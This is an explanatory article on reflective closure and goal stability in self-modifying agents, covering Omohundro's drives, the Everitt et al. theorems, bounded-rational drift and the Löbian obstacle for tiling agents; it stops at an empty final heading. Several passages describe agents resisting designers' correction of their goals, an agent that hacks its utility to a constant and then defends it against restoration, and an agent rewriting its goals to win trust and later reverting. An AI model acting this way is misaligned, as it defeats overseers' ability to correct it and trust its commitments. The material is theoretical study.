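# Reflective closure and the stability of agency under self-modification and better models

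## What is reflective closure, and what problem does it answer?

Reflective closure is a condition on agents that can change themselves. An agent satisfies it when its standards for accepting changes also apply to changes to those standards, and the result meets them. The idea belongs mainly to agent foundations, the field that studies in the abstract what an agent is and how an agent could reason about itself. It also draws on decision theory, logic and the philosophy of action. An ordinary program cannot change the rules its programmers set for it. A program that can rewrite those rules can also rewrite the test it uses to tell good rewrites from bad ones, and the model it uses to decide what else in the world is an agent.

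Suppose a program manages an archive for one owner. It stores records, repairs damaged files and releases documents to people who ask for them. All its authority comes from the owner, so it may release a document only on her instruction. It may also rewrite its own code. Over the years it learns her habits so well that it predicts every instruction before she gives it.

Which rewrites of itself can this program accept by its own standards? Does it still regard its owner as an agent, now that it can compute her next instruction without asking her? And what kind of argument could settle either question, given that the program can revise the standards and models that the argument would rely on?

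### The basic terms

An *agent*, loosely, is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. A chess program is an agent, unlike a rock rolling downhill. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For instance, a program that manages an archive might have the rule "if nobody has opened a file for ten years, move it to cheap storage". An agent's *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The archive program might gain one point for each readable record and lose fifty for each leak, so a release with a one per cent risk of a leak lowers its expected score by half a point. An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to make predictions, such as which disks will fail next month or what the owner will ask for on Monday.

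*Self-modification* is an action by which an agent changes its own later policy, goals, beliefs or methods of reasoning. The *successor* is the agent that exists afterwards, or one that the agent builds to act in its place. Version 8 of the archive program is a successor of version 7, and so is a copy that version 7 sets up in another building. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) points out that whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a technician retrains the archive program, the technician has modified it, but if the retraining routine is part of the program and the program starts it, the program has modified itself.

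The remaining terms describe kinds of argument. A *fixed point* of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. For example, 6 is a fixed point of the function that halves a number and adds three. An *invariant* is a property that every permitted step preserves. If the archive program may copy and move files but never delete them, "every record exists somewhere" stays true however long it works. A *constitutive condition* is one that something must meet to count as an agent, or as a choice, at all. Similarly, sliding a bishop along a rank doesn't count as a chess move, because the rules of chess define what a move is.

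### Closure, stability and resistance to change

Let N be the standard by which the archive program judges a proposed change, and N(c) its verdict on the change c. Most changes, such as a faster search routine, leave N as it is, but others replace it with a new standard N′. Reflective closure requires that N(c) exist for those changes too, and that the program adopt N′ only if the verdict is "accept".

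Suppose N is the rule "accept a change only if it cannot lead, now or later, to the loss of a record". A stricter N′ that also forbids changes that make records unreadable passes N. A looser N′ that allows the loss of one record in a thousand fails, because it would permit rewrites that N forbids. If the program adopts the looser standard anyway, it lacks closure. It also lacks closure if N applies only to changes in the storage and search code, because any other routine could then replace N without a check.

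Koch sorts self-modifications by depth, according to whether they change a local rule, the mechanism that revises rules, or the criterion for deciding which revisions to keep. Changing the criterion produces what Koch calls the evaluative lock. If the old criterion is used to approve its replacement, the replacement's authority comes from the old criterion. If a different criterion is used, someone has to state it and explain how it relates to the old one. Koch does not think an infinite regress follows, because a criterion only has to stay fixed during one judgement and can be revised afterwards. But any guarantee about the change then holds only relative to the criterion used to judge it.

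That limit applies to reflective closure. It requires each new standard to be approved by the previous one, but it cannot make a bad standard good. An archive program whose N is "accept anything that makes me faster" could be perfectly closed and still lose every record it holds. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own improvement code, still works under selection criteria that people set.

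Writers often confuse reflective closure with *reflective stability*, which is a different condition. A property is reflectively stable if an agent that has it, and is free to modify itself, would not choose to lose it. An agent can have closure without stability. Suppose the archive program starts with zero tolerance for lost records, and its standard permits any new standard that raises the tolerance by at most one record in ten thousand. If each increase makes the program faster, it will keep raising the tolerance, and after ten steps it will accept the loss of one record in a thousand. Each standard permitted the next, but the original would not have permitted a direct change to the last. Because permitting each step does not guarantee permitting the total change, people who want a lasting guarantee look for invariants.

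An agent can also have a reflectively stable aim without reflective closure. Suppose an archive program aims to preserve its records and would never choose to give up that aim, but its test for rewrites doesn't cover changes to the test itself. The program could still lose its aim through a faulty patch that it never evaluated.

A reflectively closed agent may change a great deal, including its standards, as long as each change meets the standards it holds at the time. Resistance to change is different from both closure and stability. A program in read-only memory keeps its goals because nothing can write to the chip. It has no standards for accepting changes, so closure does not apply to it, and it cannot modify itself, so the question of stability does not arise.

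### Where the term comes from

In mathematical logic, "reflective closure" is Solomon Feferman's term for what else a person implicitly accepts by accepting a formal theory. In agent foundations, the phrase is central to a series of papers called Axionic Agency. A third party's study notes on the first paper, *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, list its authors as David McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2, a language model, and its date as 14 December 2025. *The Sovereign Kernel* (2025), an essay dated one day earlier, asks what must stay the same inside an agent that can rewrite its goals and its models, and proposes the kernel as the answer.

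General web searches turn up only the study notes, with no original papers, peer review or outside discussion, although they may have missed a preprint. The index of the notes, *Axionic Papers*, refers readers to McFadzean's Axionic Agency Lab for the authoritative texts. It also says that the note-taker went through 78 papers in about three days plus eight hours. On the companion page, *Axionic Agency Research*, the note-taker identifies as "an AI studying the framework". Definitions taken from the notes may therefore be in the note-taker's words rather than McFadzean's, and the papers may cover points that the notes omit.

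Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, usually assumes that the system is an agent and focuses on the risk that it has the wrong goals. According to a third party's summary of its announcement, *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025), the Lab first asks when a system counts as an agent at all. The framework addresses the fear that a system could go on executing and optimising after a series of rewrites has left it with nothing that could be called choice.

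This rests on an argument about goals, which the third-party *Axionic Agency FAQ* expresses as a function, E(g, M_w, M_s). The value an agent gives an outcome depends on a goal description g, its world model M_w and its model of itself M_s. If either model changes, the valuation can change even though the wording of g stays the same. For example, the archive program has the goal "keep the owner's records private", which at first covers files. Later the program learns that its search statistics reveal what the files contain. The goal may now cover the statistics too, but no one has edited it, so a check that compares the old text with the new would find no difference.

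The example supports the conclusion that standards for self-modification have to cover changes in the world model as well as changes in the stated goals. The FAQ's much stronger conclusion, that no specification of values can stay stable while an agent's concepts improve, does not follow. The new reading of "private" may be a better reading of the same goal, and the program could ask the owner which reading she meant.

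McFadzean's framework makes strong commitments. According to third-party notes on *The Axionic Commitments* (23 December 2025), these include the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the view that values are relative to agents. According to the same notes, the framework does not guarantee human welfare or survival. Anyone who rejects a commitment is treated as outside the framework's domain rather than as having refuted it, which makes the framework hard to criticise from within. Reflective closure does not depend on these commitments, since the condition does not refer to branching worlds or the source of value.

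The third-party notes on *IV.1 — Kernel Non-Simulability (KNS)* give the fullest definition of reflective closure, as a system's ability to select a continuation of itself "via binding endorsement" while keeping the capacity to select again. A commitment is binding if it limits which successor the system can select, and advisory if the system consults it but can go ahead regardless. Suppose version 7 of the archive program requires version 8 to keep the audit log. If version 7 can read this requirement, detect the conflict and still install a version without a log, the commitment was advisory and, by this definition, the program lacks reflective closure. The definition thus makes explicit what coverage and acceptance leave implicit, that the verdict must control what happens next and that the successor must be able to judge in its turn.

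Later papers turn the phrase into a predicate, RC(s), true or false of a system in a state s. The third-party notes on *IV.6 — Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)* define an entity x as an agent, for a system in state s, exactly when refusing to count it as one would make RC(s) false. The notes don't formally define RC(s), and they describe its failure as reflective *incoherence*, while the third-party glossary *Axionic Agency* states the same test in terms of reflective *closure*. Coherence and closure are different properties. If the archive program stops counting its owner as an agent, its claim to act on her authority may contradict its other beliefs, which would make it incoherent. But it can still bind itself to a successor and go on selecting, so its closure, as the notes on Kernel Non-Simulability define it, is intact. An argument that the program *must* count her as an agent could therefore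 succeed if RC(s) means coherence and fail if it means closure.

### Two ways of counting as an agent

An entity has *agency status* with an observer if the observer counts it as an agent, and there are two separate reasons to do so.

One is prediction. An observer can ascribe beliefs and goals to a person and assume that she acts rationally on them, which philosophers call the *intentional stance*. Or the observer can use a *device model*, which predicts outputs directly from inputs and ascribes no goals. For example, given the last Friday of the quarter as input, it predicts the output "release the accounts". The archive program may switch from the intentional stance to a device model as its *modelling power* grows, meaning that it predicts her more accurately with the same computation and data.

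Such a change is an *epistemic improvement* if the program afterwards predicts its observations better by a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score. Suppose the program forecasts with probability q that the owner will approve a release, and its penalty is (1 − q)² if she approves and q² if she refuses. If the program's own estimate of the chance is p, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. The score measures how well the program predicts her approval, but has no term for whether a release *needs* her approval.

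An entity has *standing*, the normative kind of agency status, if its consent or authorisation counts. A burglar after the payroll files is an agent for prediction, since the program can better predict what he will do by modelling his goals and his beliefs about the passwords, but he has no standing to consent to a release. The opposite is true of the owner while she is under a general anaesthetic. Her goals add little to a forecast of what her body will do, but nobody else may sign in her name without her authority.

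Judging by the notes on *Agenthood as a Fixed Point*, McFadzean draws a similar distinction. An "epistemic agent" is one that a system models as an agent in order to predict it or plan around it. A "sovereign agent" must also belong to the system's authorisation lineage, the chain of creation, endorsement, delegation and consent from which the system's authority descends. The owner is in that chain and the burglar is not, regardless of how easy she is to predict or how clever he is. The glossary also uses "sovereign" for an agent whose actions are not instruments of another system's objectives. A clerk authorised to sign for the owner might be sovereign in the first sense but not the second, so "standing" is the safer word.

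The notes describe the danger as a temptation for any system that learns: "As my models improve, I will revise who counts as a 'real agent.'" If the archive program gave in to this temptation, it would reason that it can predict the owner perfectly, so she is a mechanism like any other, and her signature is therefore redundant. The last step also requires the premise that an entity keeps its standing only as long as treating it as an agent is the best way to predict it.

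Some would defend that premise. If consent matters because it expresses a will, and a complete device model explains the owner's behavior without one, her consent seems to have lost what made it matter. Others would reply that the program has its authority because she granted it, and that the grant did not depend on her being hard to predict. McFadzean's definition does not settle the dispute by itself. It requires a sovereign entity to be an agent as well as to belong to the lineage, and in that framework, whether the owner is an agent depends on RC(s).

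## When would an agent that can rewrite its goals keep them?

The simplest standard for an agent with a utility function is to accept a change if it raises expected utility. But when the change is to the utility function itself, the agent could calculate expected utility with either its current function or the new one. The usual argument that agents keep their goals assumes they use the current one.

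Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist who made this argument well known, wrote in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system that improves its own algorithms performs better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But if a rewrite accidentally alters its goals, it will do worse by its present goals for just as long. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against everything it had wanted. The agent therefore has a reason to state its goals clearly before it rewrites anything, and then to guard them.

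A page on preference stability at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he expects to murder people if he takes it. He refuses because he now thinks murder is bad. He would be content with the result after taking the pill, but he makes the decision using his current values.

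The argument about Gandhi also applies to agents with bad goals. A murderer can refuse a pill that would make him peaceful, because after taking it he would kill fewer people than he now wants to.

### When the old goals recommend new ones

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world. An agent might care about how the function is stored. For example, if its utility is the length of time for which the stored function has the value zero, it does best to overwrite the function. An agent might also be short of memory and delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and reveal this change to deter its opponent from attacking. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman and finds it the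 most interesting.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how an AI might change its goals to make a promise credible. An AI wants Alice to play Nice rather than Mean, so it promises her a reward. Suppose Nice is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. Cheating would now give it 5 and keeping the promise would give it 7, so Alice trusts it and plays Nice. The AI also gets 7 by its *old* function, so by that function too, it does better by making the change.

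Miller and colleagues argue that an agent benefits from changing its utility function if it expects the change to produce better outcomes by its current function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. Whether an agent keeps its goals therefore depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has nobody to reassure, so it keeps its goals. One that has to deal with a few powerful others will probably make some changes. Among many equal rivals, Miller and colleagues expect an agent to give up almost all of its original function for one suited to survival. They support this last prediction with a fictional story in which every small sacrifice of the original goal brings a competitive advantage, which is not guaranteed in reality.

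They also point out that an agent that can rewrite its goals can break a promise and then rewrite itself again to win back trust, so others have less reason to rely on its reputation. The agent therefore has to show Alice its new function and also convince her that it won't change back before it pays.

### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument about goals into theorems. At each time step in their model, the agent takes an action with two parts. One part is what it does in the world, and the other determines what it will be at the next step. In one version, the agent picks its next policy, πₜ₊₁. In another, it picks its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and then follows the policy that is best by that function. After each action, the agent receives a percept, which is whatever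 it observes. An agent that picks its current policy or utility function again has not modified itself.

The agent can make almost any modification at any step. It can't choose from all policies, because a policy is partly a rule for choosing policies, so if every policy were available, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. The model therefore lets the agent choose only policies that have names, such as computer programs.

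A utility function gives each history of actions and percepts a score between 0 and 1. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies the score by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a perfect score at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. In general, the maximum total is 1/(1 − γ).

An agent's choices depend on how it adds up these scores. Everitt and colleagues compare three *value functions*, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. In the formulas below, hₖ is the history through step k, and each sum runs over all steps k from the present step t onwards. E_π is the agent's expectation, calculated as if every later action will follow its present policy π. E_re is its expectation when it expects each successor to follow the successor's own policy.

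| Value function | Value of an action at step t | Gandhi takes the pill | Gandhi refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_π Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | +10 | 0 |
| Ignorant | E_π Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | 0 | 0 |
| Realistic | E_re Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | −10 | 0 |

The last two columns apply the formulas to Gandhi. He now counts each killing as −1, and the pill would make him count it as +1. He will kill ten people if he takes the pill and nobody if he refuses. The example leaves out discounting and uses scores outside the model's range, but rescaling the scores to fit would not change any choices.

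A hedonistic Gandhi plans to take the pill and then kill, and he scores each killing by the goals he will have by then. The plan scores +10, so he takes the pill. An ignorant Gandhi uses his present goals but assumes that his present, peaceful self will keep making the decisions. He expects no killings either way, so he has no reason to refuse, and a small incentive such as a sugar coating would be enough to make him take the pill. A realistic Gandhi also uses his present goals, but he correctly predicts that he would kill after taking the pill. He scores it at −10 and refuses.

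A hedonistic agent has a better option than the killing pill, which is to adopt a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Theorem 14 in the paper shows that a policy that always selects this function is optimal by the hedonistic value function, assuming that the agent can select it and that no utility can exceed 1. Every utility in the discounted sum is then 1, so the total reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

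The theorem holds whatever the agent does in the world, so the agent's behaviour can be arbitrarily bad when judged by its original goals. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility function to a constant 1. The agent then no longer needs to win games, and in the worst case it acts only to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

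An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. Theorem 15 shows that it assigns equal value to two policies that act identically in the world and differ only in the successor they select, provided that neither the utility function nor any available policy depends on past modifications. So an ignorant agent may ruin itself by accident, much as a Mars rover might run into a rock and damage its own computer.

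Miller and colleagues discuss an agent that tampers with an internal counter of its success instead of pursuing the success itself. They think the agent never changed its goal, and that its designers were mistaken about its goal, which was always to raise the counter. One could say the same of a hedonistic agent. That may be the right description of a particular machine, but if every apparent change of goals can be redescribed this way, the claim that agents keep their goals can never turn out false. The formal model avoids this problem by fixing the original utility function u₁ separately from the rule by which the agent scores the future.

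### What a realistic agent is guaranteed to keep

Theorem 16 is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. It assumes that the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function, and that *modification-independence* holds. This means that the percepts the agent expects, and the scores it gives to histories, depend on what it and its successors do in the world and not on which modifications they make. Under these assumptions, the agent's current policy acts as well at every step as its first policy would have, whatever the agent has observed. In symbols, Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)), where Q₁ is the realistic value calculated with u₁ and h is the history so far.

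The proof is by induction. The first policy, π₁, acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy at step t also acts optimally, and that one possible successor would act worse than π₁ after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than π₁, and an optimal policy would not select it. The next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after it.

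The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as the agent rewriting its code to run faster. It is also stronger than a 2012 result by Bill Hibbard, who showed that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues note that this is true even of ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent between keeping its policy and wrecking it may happen to keep it. Under Theorem 16, every optimal policy is safe, however the agent breaks ties. The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise. It also doesn't stop a chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it falsely reports wins.

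Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly true by definition. Realistic value is expected utility by the agent's present goals, with the effects of self-modification correctly predicted, so an agent that maximises it does well by those goals. The theorem is more useful for its assumptions, because modification-independence rules out the cases in which Omohundro and Miller expect goals to change. If an agent cares about the contents of its own memory, its scores depend on its modifications. In the game with Alice, the AI's modification affects what it observes next, because she sees the new utility function and responds to it. A realistic agent in that game would adopt new goals because it would judge the change by its present ones.

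Where the assumptions hold, the agent protects u₁ whether or not u₁ is any good. If the designers try to correct a mistake in it, the agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to become one that has stopped learning. A different design may avoid this second problem. Suppose the archive program's fixed goal is to do whatever the evidence shows its owner wants. New evidence about her wishes then changes its actions without changing its utility function, so the program has no reason to stop learning.

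### What happens when the agent makes small mistakes

Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. The LessWrong page adds that a less capable agent may not know which of its possible rewrites would preserve its goals. It would want a safe improvement but couldn't identify one.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculate how much harm such limits can do. They keep the earlier model, including modification-independence, but drop the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. They study four flaws: an agent may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply.

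For each flaw, they bound the agent's loss at step t, which is the value it could still obtain from then on but won't. They discount this loss only back to step t, not to the start. The table gives three of their bounds for an error ε of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, which makes the largest possible loss 10.

| Flaw | Bound on the loss at step t | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of actions | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
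| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The bound on the loss of an agent that discounts too steeply depends on its discount factor and the correct one, and it doesn't grow with time either. The loss can grow exponentially only if the agent chooses imperfectly. In this example, it can grow about tenfold every 22 steps, until the agent has lost everything it could still have gained.

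The cause is discounting. At step 1 the agent may fall short of the best possible value by at most ε. But a loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent assesses it from step 1, so any loss up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ is within the allowance. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It can take a useful action worth 1 or a useless one worth 0, and each of its policies selects the next in a fixed series. With the numbers above, the policies for the first 66 steps choose the useful action and all later ones choose the useless action. The loss assessed from step 1 is about 0.0096, which is within the allowance, but from step 67 onward the agent loses all the value it could have obtained.

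A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong goals or beliefs doesn't deteriorate in this way. It chooses successors that are best by those same goals or beliefs, so its error stays the same size.

The archive program gradually slid towards tolerating lost records, which would have been unacceptable under its original standard. In this case, the whole decline is acceptable under the original standard from the start, because that standard gives the distant future so little weight. Someone who really cares that little about the distant future has no reason to object. The decline matters if the designers included the discount factor only because long-term planning was too hard to compute, which Tětek and colleagues think likely.

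Their bounds describe the worst case and don't predict what a typical agent would do. The contrast with ordinary agents also depends on the assumption that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best at every step, while a self-modifying agent is held to that limit only at the start. The self-modifying agent's loss can then grow because nothing requires its successors to stay within ε. Having the agent check each successor against that limit might not prevent this because, as the paper points out, any reasoning the agent does about its own errors is subject to those same errors.

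When ε is zero, Tětek and colleagues' bound gives Theorem 16 with a much shorter proof. They say the theorem then holds with probability one, rather than for every history as originally stated. This correction seems to matter only if the agent gives some percepts a probability of zero. If there are finitely many percepts and all of them are possible, every finite history has a positive probability, so the two statements are equivalent.

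### Which standard should judge a new standard?

The hedonistic agent judges a change of goals by the goals it would have afterwards, and this test is far too easy to pass. Gandhi's murderous successor would approve of himself, and an agent with a utility function that always returns 1 would approve of anything. The realistic agent judges the change by its current goals. It is at least acting on those goals when it decides, but that doesn't make them right, as the murderer who refuses the peaceful pill shows.

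Neither test escapes the evaluative lock, but Koch sees three ways a criterion can still change. The environment may alter it without anyone deciding to change it. A system that can copy itself may try a new criterion on an isolated copy and judge the results by the old criterion. Or an agent may commit to an experience that it knows will change its preferences in ways it can't foresee. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these *transformative experiences*, and having a first child is a common example.

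The realistic value function suits the test on a copy, because the agent can watch what the copy does and score it by the agent's own present goals. It helps much less with a transformative experience. A person who can't predict what she will want as a parent can't predict what she will do, so she has no reliable outcome to score. The theorem doesn't cover changes that come from the environment, since the model includes only modifications that the agent chooses.

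Koch uses the term *local evaluative closure* for the stability that a criterion needs during a single judgement. This is weaker than reflective closure, because a criterion can have it without ever being used to judge its own replacement.

An agent can satisfy reflective closure and still give up its goals. In the game with Alice, a realistic agent has a standard that covers changes to its goals, and it adopts new goals because they meet that standard. The hedonistic agent also satisfies reflective closure, since it changes its utility function only in ways that pass its own standard, yet it abandons its original goals at the first opportunity. Reflective closure leads an agent to keep its goals when the agent's standard is expected utility by its present goals, it optimises and predicts correctly, and a modification affects the world only through what the successor does.

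Even the realistic agent has closure only over the changes that the model includes. It can change its policy or its utility function, but not its beliefs or its discount factor, so we can't tell from the model whether it would reject a change that damages its knowledge. Because the utility function applies directly to histories of actions and percepts, a better world model can't change what the goal means, although it could change the meaning of the archive program's privacy goal. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each successor will do, which is much harder to know when the successor reasons at least as well as the agent.

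## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

The main reason to build a better successor is that it will find actions its predecessor would have missed, so version 7 of the archive program can't decide whether to trust version 8 by checking a list of everything it will do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares) asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds greater than one's own. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) draws on earlier work for what it calls the Vingean Principle, that an agent has to be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, without knowing in advance what it will do.

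In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this idea to agents that act only on proof. A *tiling* agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build such an agent runs into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Löbian obstacle*, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

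Suppose the archive program reasons in a theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of proof. T might be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, together with facts about disks and files. The program takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning it will never lead to the loss of a record. If it finds none, it shuts down, which loses no records. Version 8 would follow the same rule with the same theory.

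Version 7 doesn't know which actions version 8 will take, but it knows that version 8 will have a proof that each one is safe. To approve version 8, version 7 must still show that actions with such proofs really are safe. Relying on T's proofs one at a time, as version 7 does whenever it acts, is different from proving in T that all of them can be relied on.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". A proof is a finite string of symbols, and one can encode such strings as numbers, so □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic that T can reason about. Löb's theorem applies to any theory that has ordinary logic, a mechanical test for its axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

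If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it proves anyway.

The proof uses three facts about such theories. If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a proof is a calculation. T proves that if A → B and A both have proofs, then B has one too. T also proves that □A implies □□A.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers yields a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

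1. Reasoning in T, assume □ψ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, there is also a proof of □ψ → φ.
2. By the third fact, □ψ has a proof as well.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. So T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By supposition, T proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By the first fact, T proves □ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1.

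### How the theorem blocks a successor

Let S(a) mean that version 8 will lose no record by taking action a. Version 7 would like to argue as follows:

- Version 8 takes an action a only if □S(a).
- For every action a, □S(a) → S(a).
- So whatever version 8 does, it will lose no record.

Version 7 can establish the first line by reading version 8's code. Suppose T also proved the second line, and let d be the action of erasing every disk. T would then prove □S(d) → S(d) and therefore, by Löb's theorem, S(d). So T would prove that erasing every disk loses no records, and approval based on T would be worthless.

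Version 7 can't avoid this problem by making an exception for d. To rule out the erasure, it would have to prove that T never proves S(d). But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so such a proof would also show that T is consistent, which a consistent T can't prove about itself.

The obstacle applies only to proofs that version 7 hasn't seen. If version 8 submitted each proof before acting, version 7 could check it and reach the same conclusion. But version 7 would then have to keep running as a supervisor, and version 8 could act only as fast as version 7 could check its proofs.

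A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested that the first agent require its successor to act only on proofs of safety in T, and to build only successors under the same restriction. The commenter noted that no agent in the series could then improve its logic. The proposal also doesn't remove the obstacle, because version 8 already follows this rule and version 7 still lacks a proof that following it is safe.

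Programmers routinely verify software without meeting this problem. They can prove that a sorting program sorts, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what their own theory can prove. The problem arises when a successor is safe only if its reasoning is sound, and that reasoning is at least as strong as the theory used to check it.

The archive program still satisfies reflective closure here, since it makes no change that fails its standard. But the standard is so strict that even an exact copy of the program can't pass it.

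### Weaker theories and endless delay

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If version 7 uses T₃, it can prove that T₂ is reliable and approve a version 8 that uses T₂. Version 9 can then use T₁ and version 10 can use T₀, but version 10 can't approve a successor by this method because the chain has no weaker theory. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand successors, but each would still have a weaker theory than its predecessor.

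Marcello's Waterfall, named after Marcello Herreshoff, avoids this problem with an endless series of theories, each supporting trust in the next. However, an agent that reasons this way may put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the *procrastination paradox* in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

Suppose the owner asks the archive program to make a backup but sets no deadline. Each morning a new version takes over, and it may leave the backup for the next day only if it can prove that a backup will eventually happen. If today's version trusts that whatever its successor proves is true, it can wait, because tomorrow's version will either make the backup or prove that one will eventually happen. Every later version can prove the same thing and wait too, so the backup is never made.

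The conclusion is false, but the theory may still be consistent, because no finite number of days without a backup contradicts the claim that one will happen later. A deadline would prevent the paradox, because the version running on the last day would have no successor to leave the job to.

According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest ways of adding self-trust lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* names two methods that avoid both problems. One is the Consistency Waterfall, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough for a goal such as "never lose a record", if the theory can calculate what happens at each step. If a theory proved that no record would ever be lost and one was, it could also prove the loss by a finite calculation, so it would be inconsistent. But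 the next theory's consistency doesn't show that a backup will ever happen, so it gives the current agent no reason to postpone one.

The other method, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every successor use the same theory. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a weakened principle of self-trust: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. So a proof about κ steps supports a conclusion about one step fewer. Induction shows that the extended theory is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the principle holds trivially. If the whole theory is true when κ is n, then everything it proves about κ is true of n, which is what the principle requires when κ is n + 1.

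Let "safe" mean that the program will lose no record in the next κ steps. Version 7 spends one step installing version 8, which loses nothing. Version 8 acts only if it proves that the κ steps after that will be free of loss. If κ is greater than 0, version 7 can conclude that κ − 1 of those steps will be free of loss, which makes κ steps including the installation. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show. Version 7 can therefore approve version 8, and version 8 can approve version 9 by the same argument. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a discussion on LessWrong, confirms that such an agent can always tile and never "discovers" anything about κ.

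The method also prevents procrastination. If the program has to prove that a backup will happen within κ steps, the proof must cover the case in which κ is 0, so the program can't rely on its successor to make the backup. But this requirement also stops it from postponing the backup for a good reason, unless it can prove by other means that the backup will follow.

Version 7 can't prove within its theory that version 8 is safe for any number of steps, although an outside observer who accepts the argument by induction can conclude this. Version 7 can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. The method also doesn't yet produce agents that find the best available action. In the same LessWrong discussion, the agents that provably tile are *satisficers*, which accept any action that is good enough, and *meliorizers*, which improve on a fallback plan.

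*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* also raises the problem of *naturalistic self-trust*. An agent is a physical process, and it should be able to judge its own reasoning as it would judge any other physical process. A calculator's record of a million correct answers is a reason to trust its next one. Agents that rely only on proof have no obvious way to apply this kind of evidence to themselves.

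### Feferman's reflective closure

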